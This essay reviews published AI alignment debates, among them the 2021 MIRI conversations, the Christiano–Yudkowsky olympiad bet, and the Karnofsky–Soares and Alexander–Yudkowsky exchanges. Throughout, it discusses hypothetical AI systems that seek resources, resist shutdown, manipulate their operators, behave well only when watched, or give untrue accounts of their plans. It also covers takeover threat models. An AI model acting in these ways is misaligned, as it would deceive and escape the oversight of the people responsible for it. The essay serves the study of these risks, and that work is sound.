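Another commenter wanted to keep the competition, because people are good at competitive games and will search hard for evidence that helps their side. This commenter would assign the sides at random to stop participants from becoming too attached to a position. Random assignment might produce a thorough list of arguments, but it would also hide what the participants believe, so readers could no longer learn where they actually disagree. A third suggestion was to label each dialogue as collaboration, debate or explanation, so that readers would at least know how to interpret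 a concession.

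## The 2021 MIRI conversations on how hard alignment is

On 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky began a Discord chat with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, by saying he thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult". He said some people seemed to disagree, and he hoped the two of them could settle the question that day. They couldn't, and the chat became the first in a series of conversations with at least eleven participants. MIRI released the last of them around the end of February 2022, according to its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). A public question session followed on 2 March, and *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022) invited questions even from people who hadn't read the whole series.

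Soares moderated the first conversation. The EA Forum's page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, also lists Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, along with people from DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment work.

MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". *2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting them, and Matthew Graves with helping to format them. This formatting chore later led LessWrong to build its own dialogue software. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, put some messages in a clearer order, and removed the names of people who didn't want to be cited. Readers can therefore see false starts that participants in a LessWrong dialogue could have deleted, including a message that Ngo retracted.

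Between sessions, Ngo wrote summaries of both sides in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected them. In one summary, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky predicted alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this wording amounted to giving up, but accepted it once Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

In a November preface, Yudkowsky admitted that he can look evasive early in the dialogue, because he had come to make points, while Ngo wanted to ask questions. He also asked readers not to describe any argument in the dialogue as his main one, because what he argues depends on what the other person doubts.

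### Why a safe AI might be too weak to help

Yudkowsky started by arguing to Ngo that the world would face a deadline once someone built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could be scaled up until it was dangerous. An AGI is an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. At best, he thought, only a few groups would have such a system for the first three months to two years. After that, he expected so many groups to have one that somebody would scale it up too far and destroy the world.

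One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AI to stop this, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act. He reasoned that the act must require an AI more capable than people, because otherwise people could do it now. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI systems run on. He said he didn't plan to do this and used the example to show roughly how powerful the act had to be. The AI for the act he had in mind would be easier to align, but that act would also be politically unacceptable.

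Any system that does work this hard, such as designing a nanomachine, has to search through a huge number of possible actions for those that lead to the desired result. Yudkowsky called this consequentialism. He expected a search that could find a working nanomachine to be close to one that could find a way past the AI's operators, because both have to work out which actions lead to which outcomes. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, where almost everything it learns also applies to blue ones, even though nobody asked it to drive those.

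Yudkowsky expected training to produce such general skills because they solve many smaller problems at once. Natural selection favored early humans who were good at things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other. The same brains later built nuclear power plants, though natural selection had never favored that skill.

Finally, developers would have to get all this right on the first try, because one mistake with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone. Yudkowsky was predicting what researchers using current methods would build first, not claiming that a safe design was impossible. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

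Much of the argument depends on the deadline, because an AI too weak for a pivotal act might still be very useful if governments could hold back dangerous projects for decades. Ngo suggested two less drastic acts. An AI could help monitor AGI projects so well that the United States and China could work together without fearing that the other was racing in secret, or it could produce evidence of the danger strong enough to persuade leaders to slow down. But he thought arguing about geopolitics would be a poor use of their time, so in these first sessions they mostly argued about how AI systems think.

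### Skill at science without goals

Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard. He was more hopeful because he expected less capable systems to do most of the work. As a pivotal act, he proposed having AI systems make progress on alignment faster than humans can. This would require the systems to become very good at research before they became very good at seeking power.

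He thought humans were a misleading guide to whether this would happen. People combine scientific ability with ambition, but evolution shaped them to survive in a harsh environment and compete with each other. They also inherit little of their parents' knowledge, and having to relearn it favors general, self-directed learners. A neural network trained on mathematics faces none of these pressures. Because evolution hardly optimized human brains for science, he expected an AI to match Einstein's scientific ability well before it matched his ability to take over the world.

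Ngo's first test case was an AI that proves theorems. He expected it could go far beyond human ability without goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he accepted that a superhuman theorem prover might be much easier to build safely than other powerful systems. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence for one machine-readable proof just beyond human reach, he would see a plausible route to survival.

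After that concession, Ngo wanted to know how capable a system could become before it turned dangerous, while Yudkowsky wanted to know what anyone would do with the system at that point. Yudkowsky didn't think a theorem prover could help. He said that if a rock were enough to save the world, he could build a very safe one. When Ngo asked him to summarise Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted he could do so without making it a straw man, because he couldn't see why theorem proving would tell them much about alignment research.

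Ngo then turned from mathematics to science. Yudkowsky thought science was more dangerous because a scientist must form hypotheses about the real world and usually plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their effects. Ngo replied that this is a matter of degree, since an AI that studies particle collider data needs to understand far less about how to affect the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI limited to data it had no part in collecting would be safer, but again knew of no pivotal act it could perform.

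Ngo also described an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason brilliantly over that time but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember its plans for longer. Yudkowsky pointed to the language model Transformer-XL, which he remembered as having trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then being able to handle about 4,000. An AI might therefore remember its plans for longer than it was trained to. He considered deliberate limits on memory a sensible precaution but did not think they would make the problem safe.

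Ngo's proposal also depends on developers leaving the limit in place. Companies that sell agents for long tasks have since been removing it on purpose. This makes people less likely to use his safer design, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about what training can produce.

The exchange stalled most clearly when Ngo asked what science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky answered that he had tried to explain this to many people, with little success. He argued that Ngo should expect to be biased even without knowing the details, because someone who doesn't know what two abilities share will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo replied that there is also an opposite bias, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would expect every mind both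 to see and to hear. Because the two biases point in opposite directions, an outsider can't use them to tell who was right.

On 8 September Yudkowsky compared his opponents to inventors of perpetual motion machines. He said that when he refuted one design, they came back with a more complicated one, without understanding the general principle. He thought people could only learn that principle through exercises, as a child learns that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 by moving apples around, but he hadn't worked out which exercises to set. This may accurately describe how he came to his view. But it left Ngo unable to check or refute the central premise, because failing to see it counted as a sign that he needed more practice.

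### Obedience and plans for people to carry out

Ngo also proposed giving a powerful AI safer goals. He thought a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as plausibly as making paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal that an AI might pursue whatever the consequences. If developers trained an AI on a lot of data that rewarded following instructions, its drive to obey might become about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but Ngo thought obedience that strong would be a good starting point.

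Yudkowsky asked Ngo whether an AI's instinct to obey would be as strong as the human instinct to maximise the number of one's genes in later generations. Natural selection optimised for that, yet people use contraception. Ngo answered that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it, while an AI could understand obedience. Yudkowsky said that hard optimisation still tends to produce a desire for things that correlated with the target in training. Ngo suggested that the obvious correlate of obedience was doing whatever earns a high rating from people, and that the AI would learn to do that.

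Ngo makes a good point about concepts, and language models trained to follow instructions do understand what an instruction is. But a model can understand a goal without having it, as his own example of ratings shows.

Yudkowsky also believed that it would be easier to train an AI to pursue paperclips than obedience, even if training could instil simple goals perfectly. To explain why, he asked why a book of regulations is so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. Reality is complicated, so a simple goal can require complicated behavior, and a set of rules that produced equally good behavior would be too long to write. Ngo accepted this, but he had said he wasn't trying to replace goals with rules. He was asking why obedience would be a less natural high-level goal than paperclips, and the argument about rules didn't answer that. By then it was 11.30 at night for Ngo, and they agreed to come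 back to the question. At the next session, he chose to start somewhere else because he thought it would be more useful.

Jaan Tallinn, who read the exchange afterwards, offered another reason for rules. They make an agent easier for others to predict and trust, and people accept less competence in return. Ngo agreed. On this view, Yudkowsky's comparison shows that obedience makes an agent less competent, but people might still prefer an obedient one.

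In the second session, Ngo asked about an AI that writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this changed little, because a plan that works leads the world to a particular outcome, and the AI has to search for steps that would do so. He thought the danger comes from this search. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine with no mind that emits whatever output will result in the most paperclips. If killing its builders led to more paperclips, it would emit something that killed them.

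Ngo proposed a narrower version, a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous. But he added that anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, which would turn it into the system they had been trying to avoid.

Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators. He also doubted that an AI would divide its thinking that way. Ngo had said that the two categories were only a rough description of what might emerge from training, much as people can tell thinking from walking without these being different kinds of action. Ngo needed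 a reason to expect the harmful share to be large or small, and neither of them had one.

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to finding an observation that might settle part of their disagreement when they discussed AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins without any general understanding of the world. Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from this, and Yudkowsky said the question was a possible crux for him. If the two tasks were alike, people could perhaps use a later version of AlphaFold to design nanomachines safely. Yudkowsky expected them to differ, but he counted a narrow AI that could design nanotechnology among the more plausible miracles that could save the world.

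Ngo built on this kind of example in a document dated 25 September, which MIRI published in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views and wanted to state his own. He began by observing that AI systems had solved several famous challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need.

By the end of the series, Ngo thought more debate would be unproductive. In a passage quoted in the closing question session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he wrote that he found Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible but too weak to support such strong conclusions. He blamed the impasse on their different attitudes to high-level abstractions, and saw the same problem in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. He suggested that people instead try to adopt Yudkowsky's way of thinking until they could derive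 his conclusions themselves and explain them in a new way.

### Smooth or abrupt progress

The debate with Hanson had been about whether one AI could race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI abilities had since grown greatly without self-improvement, and that he might have missed this because he had focused on what Hanson wanted to argue about. He still expected an abrupt change at some point. On 20 and 21 September he discussed this with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and with Christiano, who expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly steady progress.

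Christiano thought AI would develop like computers, aircraft and most other technologies. These usually start out too crude to matter much, and by the time they have large effects, an industry has grown up around them and progress is predictable. He thought Yudkowsky expected AI to be like nuclear weapons, and even those took years and tens of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky answered that he worried so much about AGI because he expected it to be different. He argued that having 95% of the technology needed to build a self-replicating organism doesn't produce 95% of its effects, or even 10%.

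They tested these views on Go. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, and Yudkowsky saw this as a jump. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind had been about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. He then redid the calculation with Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and by DeepMind's figures, the later AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and other distortions, Christiano settled on ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

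Christiano kept his general view, arguing that few people had invested in Go before DeepMind did, and that crowded and valuable fields leave less room for sudden jumps. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth trends look for measures that happen to be smooth.

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano might disagree less than they thought. Yudkowsky had said that an AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years to go from below human level to far above it, and the upper end was about what Christiano expected. She asked for their probabilities across that range. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI able to do this in two hours would come after one able to do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

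Christiano guessed that the time needed for the leap might halve each year. Two years is about 8,760 times as long as two hours, so shrinking the leap from two years to two hours would take about 13 halvings, or 13 years. The slower leap would be over long before then. Yudkowsky had no comparable curve. He pointed to early humans, who had little effect on the planet for a very long time and then a large one, and said that an observer would have learned very little from measuring their impact early on.

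This also explains why they had so much trouble finding something to bet on. Both expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary, and Yudkowsky expected that to change only near the end, when it would be too late to collect on a bet. He named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including programmers of ordinary skill earning $10 million a year, a training run costing $10 trillion, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first, and thought the second would come only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

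Christiano was willing to bet on growth. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put a 25% chance on four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation drives real growth above 10% a year. But Yudkowsky could win early only if the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, and Christiano admitted this was an unsatisfying way to settle a bet.

### The olympiad forecast

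They found a usable question in the comments in November 2021. The IMO Grand Challenge was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance of happening by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

Christiano (2022) set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold in that year's contest under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky's forecast had been slightly different, that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and he had rejected the Grand Challenge's condition that the developers publish the AI's code beforehand. After emailing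 him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest, except for certain combinations of topics, when he used the third instead.

Neither man expected an AI to win gold, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. Christiano proposed scoring the result in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in how much the result favors one forecaster. A gold would give Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, and no gold would give Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought doubling anyone's credibility over this was far too much, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little.

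He also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yet he thought the forecast had little bearing on the dispute that had prompted it. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to break, and success would have little economic effect. Other questions would have been more informative, but the two hadn't found one on which they clearly disagreed.

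In July 2025, just before the results, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%. Christiano posted rules there for when he would concede. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit, within 4.5 hours for each day's set. It could write its proofs in ordinary language, and he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

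OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the company's experimental language model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes its score as 35 out of 42 points. Google DeepMind reached the same level. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the olympiad's organisers certified only Google's result because OpenAI had not officially entered.

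Christiano conceded, so Yudkowsky won his bit, and Manifold shows the market as resolved on 9 December. But neither system solved the hardest problem that year. *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* notes that both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. In 2022 a commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest warned that gold would be much easier for an AI than the hardest problem, since several of the other problems might suit a machine.

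Observers disagreed about how much the gold medals meant. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) called them "a big deal", because gold had looked unlikely on prediction markets and the labs had used general language models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder. This fits Christiano's expectation that a gold would probably come in a year with convenient problems, but fits less well with his doubt that a language model could solve the most inventive problems. The 2025 systems didn't test that doubt much, because they failed to solve the hardest problem.

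Before the results, Christiano wrote that he had at first thought gold was out of reach by 2025, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty because he knew the contest well, and that progress in mathematics had since been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Another reason the gold medals are weak evidence about whether progress is smooth or abrupt is that they came from general language models, which belong to the fast-growing industry whose progress he had called increasingly predictable.

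The medals also bear on Ngo's first example. He had expected AI systems to be able to write difficult proofs before they could take over the world, and by 2025 this had happened. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2021 that this could happen, but objected that proofs would not be enough to save anyone.

### Reviews and later editions

Many readers found the series hard to get through. One EA Forum user who had found the posts long and difficult recommended that others like him read a short exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky in the comments. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised their dispute in the essay on takeoff speeds that also assessed Hanson's record. MIRI's newsletter recommended another of Alexander's essays, about a related dialogue in which Yudkowsky criticised biology-based forecasts of AGI.

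In September 2025 the series also came out as AI-generated podcasts. Barnett (2025) describes them in *2021 MIRI Conversations* as a personal project, made because he liked listening to audio and the existing versions weren't good. He asks listeners to remember that the conversations are from 2021.

In a LessWrong review, Habryka thought the first exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky might be the best of the series. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares said seemed important and obvious to him, but he found the argument "kind of closed off" because a reader who accepts it has little idea what to do next. He wrote that the argument makes much of what people call alignment research begin to look pointless. Because many researchers' jobs and funding depend on the argument being wrong, he doubted that the field could take it seriously.

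He regretted not engaging with the argument more closely. For about two years he had invested in a community whose plans assumed the argument was false, and which he thought had helped AI companies move faster in the hope of gaining influence over them. He called this one of the biggest mistakes of his life. When someone pointed out that the post hadn't existed two years earlier, he replied that he had probably helped edit an early version 18 to 20 months before.

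Habryka next wanted a dialogue in which people who already accepted the argument, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, discussed what to do. In the published series, Yudkowsky mostly explained to people who disagreed with him why their proposals would fail. Those explanations are useful for anyone with a new proposal, but Habryka already agreed with them.

Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was "quite wrong", but that the danger remained. They argued that GPT models show a system can be quite intelligent without pursuing its own goals. They also thought that AI systems and people divide the world into similar concepts, which would make human values easier to convey. And they believed developers could keep an AI from learning about human psychology or deception by controlling its training data.

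However, the same commenter worried that economic pressure would lead companies to hand over more and more control, because a tool that needs a person at every step can work only as fast as that person. The agents on sale by 2026 suggest that this worry was well founded. They also weaken the commenter's first argument, because companies built many of them from the same kind of language model that was supposed to show intelligence without goals.

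## Dialogues about particular alignment proposals

In 2021 Ngo hoped that AI systems would do most of the work on alignment, and he and Yudkowsky argued in general terms about what such systems would be like. Soares later discussed the same hope with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, but they worked step by step through one specific way of training the AI. The discussion began in late 2022, when Soares read drafts for Karnofsky's blog and told him they left out a key difficulty. They argued about it on Slack. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarizes where they agreed, where they disagreed, and what might change their minds.

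### An AI that imitates an alignment researcher

Both men thought an AI would be dangerous if it met three conditions: it was powerful enough to overpower humanity; it pursued the instrumental subgoals that Russell and LeCun argued about in 2019, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown; and it couldn't be relied on to avoid obviously dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon.

They also agreed that rewarding a system for ever more impressive results would probably produce such an AI, because it pushes the system towards those subgoals. Developers can punish only the misbehavior they notice, so the system learns to behave well when it could be caught.

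Karnofsky thought other kinds of training might avoid this. He chose a simple scheme that he considered well towards the safe end. In it, developers build a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text. Karnofsky and Soares assumed that this would give it the raw ability to do the work of today's best alignment researchers. The developers then use a little reinforcement learning (training by reward), perhaps ten episodes, to make the model act exactly as one particular researcher would. Both agreed that a fully faithful imitation would be safe, because a human researcher also seeks resources and options to some extent but wouldn't do anything monstrous to get them.

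Karnofsky didn't think anyone would build this scheme, but he wanted to use it to judge how likely developers were to succeed by luck. If it had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would conclude that developers using more realistic methods might get lucky too. If the chance was 10% or less, he would conclude that they needed something much better, such as a big advance in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

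### Why Soares expected it to fail

Soares was about 85% confident that a model able to do useful research would also have dangerous subgoals. Karnofsky explained his reasoning with the example of a model learning to predict an imaginary researcher called Alice. He described the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers, each of which gains influence when it helps predict the next piece of text.

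At first the model picks up easy patterns, such as that Alice says her favorite color is blue, and that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network, she starts on another. These patterns stop helping once Alice has decoded many neurons and has to rethink her whole approach, because her next step is unlike anything in her past and her plan doesn't specify it.

Soares thought the model would then either learn the general habits that Alice relies on or fail to learn them and drift. These habits include asking what she is really trying to achieve, getting into a position with more knowledge and more options, and removing obstacles. They are useful for almost any goal, so they would keep working when the model went beyond its training, including on goals nobody intended. A model that drifted might decode the first neuron a second time, and would be harmless but no use for research.

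The model might still learn Alice's decency along with her habits. Soares expected decency to take far more training, partly because Alice's behavior is weak evidence of it. Even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad plan. A model can therefore predict her restraint correctly while being wrong about her motives.

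The two kinds of habit also differ in how errors get corrected. A model that is slightly bad at gaining resources can detect the failure and correct itself, but nothing similar corrects a slight error in its values. Soares was especially worried about reflection, the kind of thinking in which a person realises that they never cared about X and only wanted Y. He thought original research requires a lot of reflection, which could leave a model with goals far from Alice's.

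### The crux

Karnofsky had two doubts. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough, since he was asking the model only to avoid egregious acts, not to share all human values. He also thought alignment research might need less reflection than Soares assumed. He could imagine a system that was "dumb in many ways" and rarely questioned its goals, but still did excellent research.

He suggested that the second doubt might be the more important crux. If he came to agree with Soares that good research requires so much reflection, he would also expect the model to end up in situations so strange that its training in decency no longer held. Soares's argument also depends on the claim that research requires this much reflection, because otherwise developers could get the research without the danger. The claim is therefore close to a double crux, and it is narrower than anything Ngo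 and Yudkowsky agreed on in 2021.

When Karnofsky asked where the 85% came from, Soares described a game. He would propose a way for the trained model to go wrong, and Karnofsky would name a situation in the training data that would have penalised it. Soares would then propose a subtler failure, or something shallower that the model could have learned instead. Soares would win if Karnofsky had to rely on exotic training data. Karnofsky would win if Soares had to claim that the model had learned unnatural concepts, or if the model could perform a pivotal act before the failure occurred.

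Soares said he had in effect played this game against himself many times, but admitted that the moves were all invented and that players would struggle to agree on whose were less believable. Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. He doubted that Soares had thought the matter through as well as Soares believed, and he pictured creative work differently. He also thought that several machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, had understood the idea and rejected it, though he was very unsure of this. Even with much more thought, he could imagine reaching perhaps 70%.

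The game still improves on the exercises Yudkowsky had wanted people to do in 2021 but hadn't worked out, because a sceptic can try it. One reader played both attacker and defender and reported the result in the comments under *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. The attacker first suggested that the AI might kill the people making AI more powerful. The defender answered that the training text would contain plenty of arguments against this, and that text in which Alice murders people would be a very poor prediction of Alice. The attacker then proposed that the AI might devise a system that leaves Alice feeling no responsibility for the deaths. The defender pictured a biology company with a bureaucracy so opaque that its staff build a bioweapon without any of them meaning to. The defender had no training example that ruled this out, but thought it was a wild departure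 from studying neurons.

The reader moved slightly towards Karnofsky, but couldn't tell whether repeated reflection would take the model that far from its training, as Soares feared, or whether the attacker had needed an implausible story. One amateur played both sides, so the exercise is weak evidence about the outcome. Karnofsky and Soares did not publish a round of their own, though at least one other reader asked them to.

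### What would have changed their minds

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his view if an AI became, in some sense, the main contributor to a really useful piece of alignment research. The bar was roughly the 20th percentile of a list of recent work, including papers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. This would count only if developers had trained the AI much as they trained models in early 2023, and if it still seemed silly in many ways or showed few signs of reflection. Karnofsky would change his own view if AI systems were quite often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, without anything comparable appearing in alignment.

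Soares liked how explicit this was but expected the signal to be unclear, because he considered much existing alignment work hopeless. Karnofsky saw the same problem, since each of them would feel vindicated if an AI wrote papers that impressed Karnofsky but not Soares. Karnofsky had no test for his other doubt, because the situations in which Soares expected decency to fail were too exotic to observe in advance.

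Companies have since changed how they train AI, which has made the test harder to apply. By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial share of AI research under human direction, but developers had trained the leading ones with far more reinforcement learning than Karnofsky's scheme allowed. A reader who reviewed the post after OpenAI released o1 and o3 already wondered why Karnofsky had thought a small amount would be enough. If one of these newer systems writes an excellent alignment paper, Soares can reply that its training also taught it dangerous subgoals, and Karnofsky had agreed that heavy training on results would do so.

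### One participant's account

Karnofsky wrote the whole summary and guessed that he and Soares had spent more time on it than on the Slack exchange. It is much easier to follow than the MIRI transcripts. It labels whose view each part describes, and includes Soares's remarks in the text and footnotes. Soares reviewed it in full and broadly endorsed the description of his argument, though he would have chosen somewhat different words.

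Readers can therefore trust that Karnofsky understood Soares, but they can't see how he reached that understanding, because they have only a few quoted messages from the conversation. Karnofsky also chose the training scheme and had the last word on most points. Soares published the notes that started the discussion as *Truth and Advantage*. They give his side in his own words, but because he wrote them before the discussion, they contain his first statement of the problem to Karnofsky but not his answers to the objections.

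Karnofsky reported some change in his views. He had not understood this line of argument before, and he found it much more reasonable than the abstract theorems about rational agents that he had thought were meant to support a similar conclusion. He couldn't say whether his overall estimate of the danger had changed. The summary reports no comparable change in Soares, who added that this difficulty was only one of several independent reasons for his pessimism.

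A moderator who chose the post for LessWrong's curated list thought it might be the best public write-up of a double crux they knew of. They particularly praised Karnofsky's effort to state Soares's view in a form Soares would accept. A reader found the label confusing because the post never mentions double crux. The reader then learned that the moderator meant the way of thinking rather than the formal method.

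Other readers questioned a premise that Karnofsky and Soares shared, that a faithful imitation of a decent researcher would be safe. When a commenter suggested imagining a real person sped up 100 times, Karnofsky thought that would be safe too. Others weren't sure, since a person who thinks for that long might talk themselves into something terrible. The reviewer who asked about reinforcement learning added that many people would abuse unlimited power, so even a perfect copy might not be safe. The reviewer also worried that a good enough imitation would be dangerous and a poor one useless, with perhaps nothing in between. In a closed discussion, neither person has a reason to question a premise they share.

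One researcher in the comments gave a real example of the reflection Soares had in mind, which the summary lacked. The researcher had tried for several weeks to prove a result, became convinced it was false, and then asked why they had wanted it and how else they could get the same benefit. An AI with this habit might find that the safety property its developers asked for was impossible, and then look for loopholes. But the researcher gave the argument less weight than Soares did, because they thought most of the work in research is finding good partial models rather than abandoning bad ones. Another commenter objected that top scientists are mostly sane and haven't done a huge amount of soul-searching.

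### Alexander and Yudkowsky on how an AI gets its goals

*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* is a lightly edited chat that Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky held as a follow-up to the MIRI conversations. Alexander came with a list of questions and mostly asked Yudkowsky to explain.

Alexander began with the example of a child whose parents punish stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children seem to learn the first at least partly. He asked why Yudkowsky expected AI systems to learn only the second, and whether researchers could find out what makes the difference and build it into those systems.

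Yudkowsky answered that punishment works on children because evolution has already given them the parts from which to build a conscience. He compared this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather, which a species without that mechanism would not do. Alexander offered a simpler explanation. A five-year-old tries both never stealing and stealing only when they expect not to get caught, but is so bad at stealing that they get caught anyway. They settle on never stealing and don't reconsider when they grow up and could get away with it.

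Yudkowsky cited the Wason selection task as evidence that people have built-in social instincts. In this puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do badly when the rule concerns letters and numbers but much better when it concerns cheating, such as drinking under age. One reader of *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* suspected that people do better because they already know the drinking rule. Another reader tested this idea on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. It failed the standard puzzle ten times out of ten but solved nine out of ten versions about keeping hands off hot stoves, which don't involve cheating. The test was small, and the model may have copied a human pattern from its training text, but the result suggests that people's better performance on cheating puzzles is poor evidence for an evolved cheating detector.

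Yudkowsky estimated how much information evolution could have written into the brain. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, or two bits per pair, which makes 750 megabytes. He guessed that 90% is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, leaving 7.5 megabytes. A brain with around 100 trillion connections grows from those instructions, whereas training a neural network adjusts a huge number of connections directly.

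Alexander then asked whether an AI with the same basic structure as a brain and the same experiences as a child would turn out the same. He expected that it would, perhaps by definition. Yudkowsky thought it obviously would not. After rereading the exchange, Alexander decided that he had confused two kinds of learning. In humans, evolution and childhood are separate stages that use different methods, whereas an AI goes through both in one step. He said he would have to rethink his other views in light of this, and dropped the topic.

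Published dialogues rarely show someone changing their mind so clearly, but several readers thought Alexander had given in too soon. They argued that training an AI corresponds only to childhood, while evolution corresponds to the engineers who choose the network's structure, learning rules and rewards. Alexander had asked whether engineers could copy evolution's design, and Yudkowsky had replied that training wouldn't produce it. One reader pointed out that nobody had suggested it would, since people could write those 7.5 megabytes themselves. That objection seems right given what Alexander asked, although nobody knows how to write such a design, and Yudkowsky had already said this about empathy.

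Alexander also asked what goals an AI would learn from playing the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky thought this could go well, even with an AI about as general as a person, as long as the tests exactly matched the training, nothing the AI did in training could harm anyone, and the score captured everything the developers wanted. He said alignment is difficult because no known task that could save the world meets those conditions. This is one of the clearest short statements of his position, and he gave it only because Alexander asked about a case simple enough to go well.

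Yudkowsky added that an AI able to discuss its Minecraft strategies with human teammates would be a huge advance for alignment, because people could see what it was planning. A reader asked whether Meta's Cicero, which negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, had already done this. Another answered that Cicero's developers had trained it to say things that help it win, and that these needn't be true. By 2026 many AI agents described their plans in plain English, but those descriptions may also be untrue.

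Some readers were more interested in how Alexander asked his questions. One listed his habits, such as saying how little he knew about a subject before asking for an explanation, and stopping when he needed time to think. These habits made the dialogue easy to follow, but they also meant that the strongest objections to Yudkowsky came from the comments.

### Fernandez and Soares on what training is likely to find

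Ronny Fernandez talked to Soares partly to explain the views of Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who argue that AI is easier to control than MIRI thinks. Fernandez had changed his mind a fair amount after speaking with Pope, and someone suggested that he might be able to get their arguments across to Soares. Fernandez and Soares published their chat logs on LessWrong.

Soares and Fernandez discussed whether ordinary training, with no special effort at alignment, would produce an AI that wants what people want. Soares made a counting argument that a model can do well in training in many ways, few of which involve caring about the right things. Fernandez largely agreed, so they spent much of the conversation establishing common ground. He raised the possibility that developers could reward a model for so many of the things they want that it would learn human values fairly accurately. Soares doubted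 this for the same reason, and neither found a way to make the argument formal.

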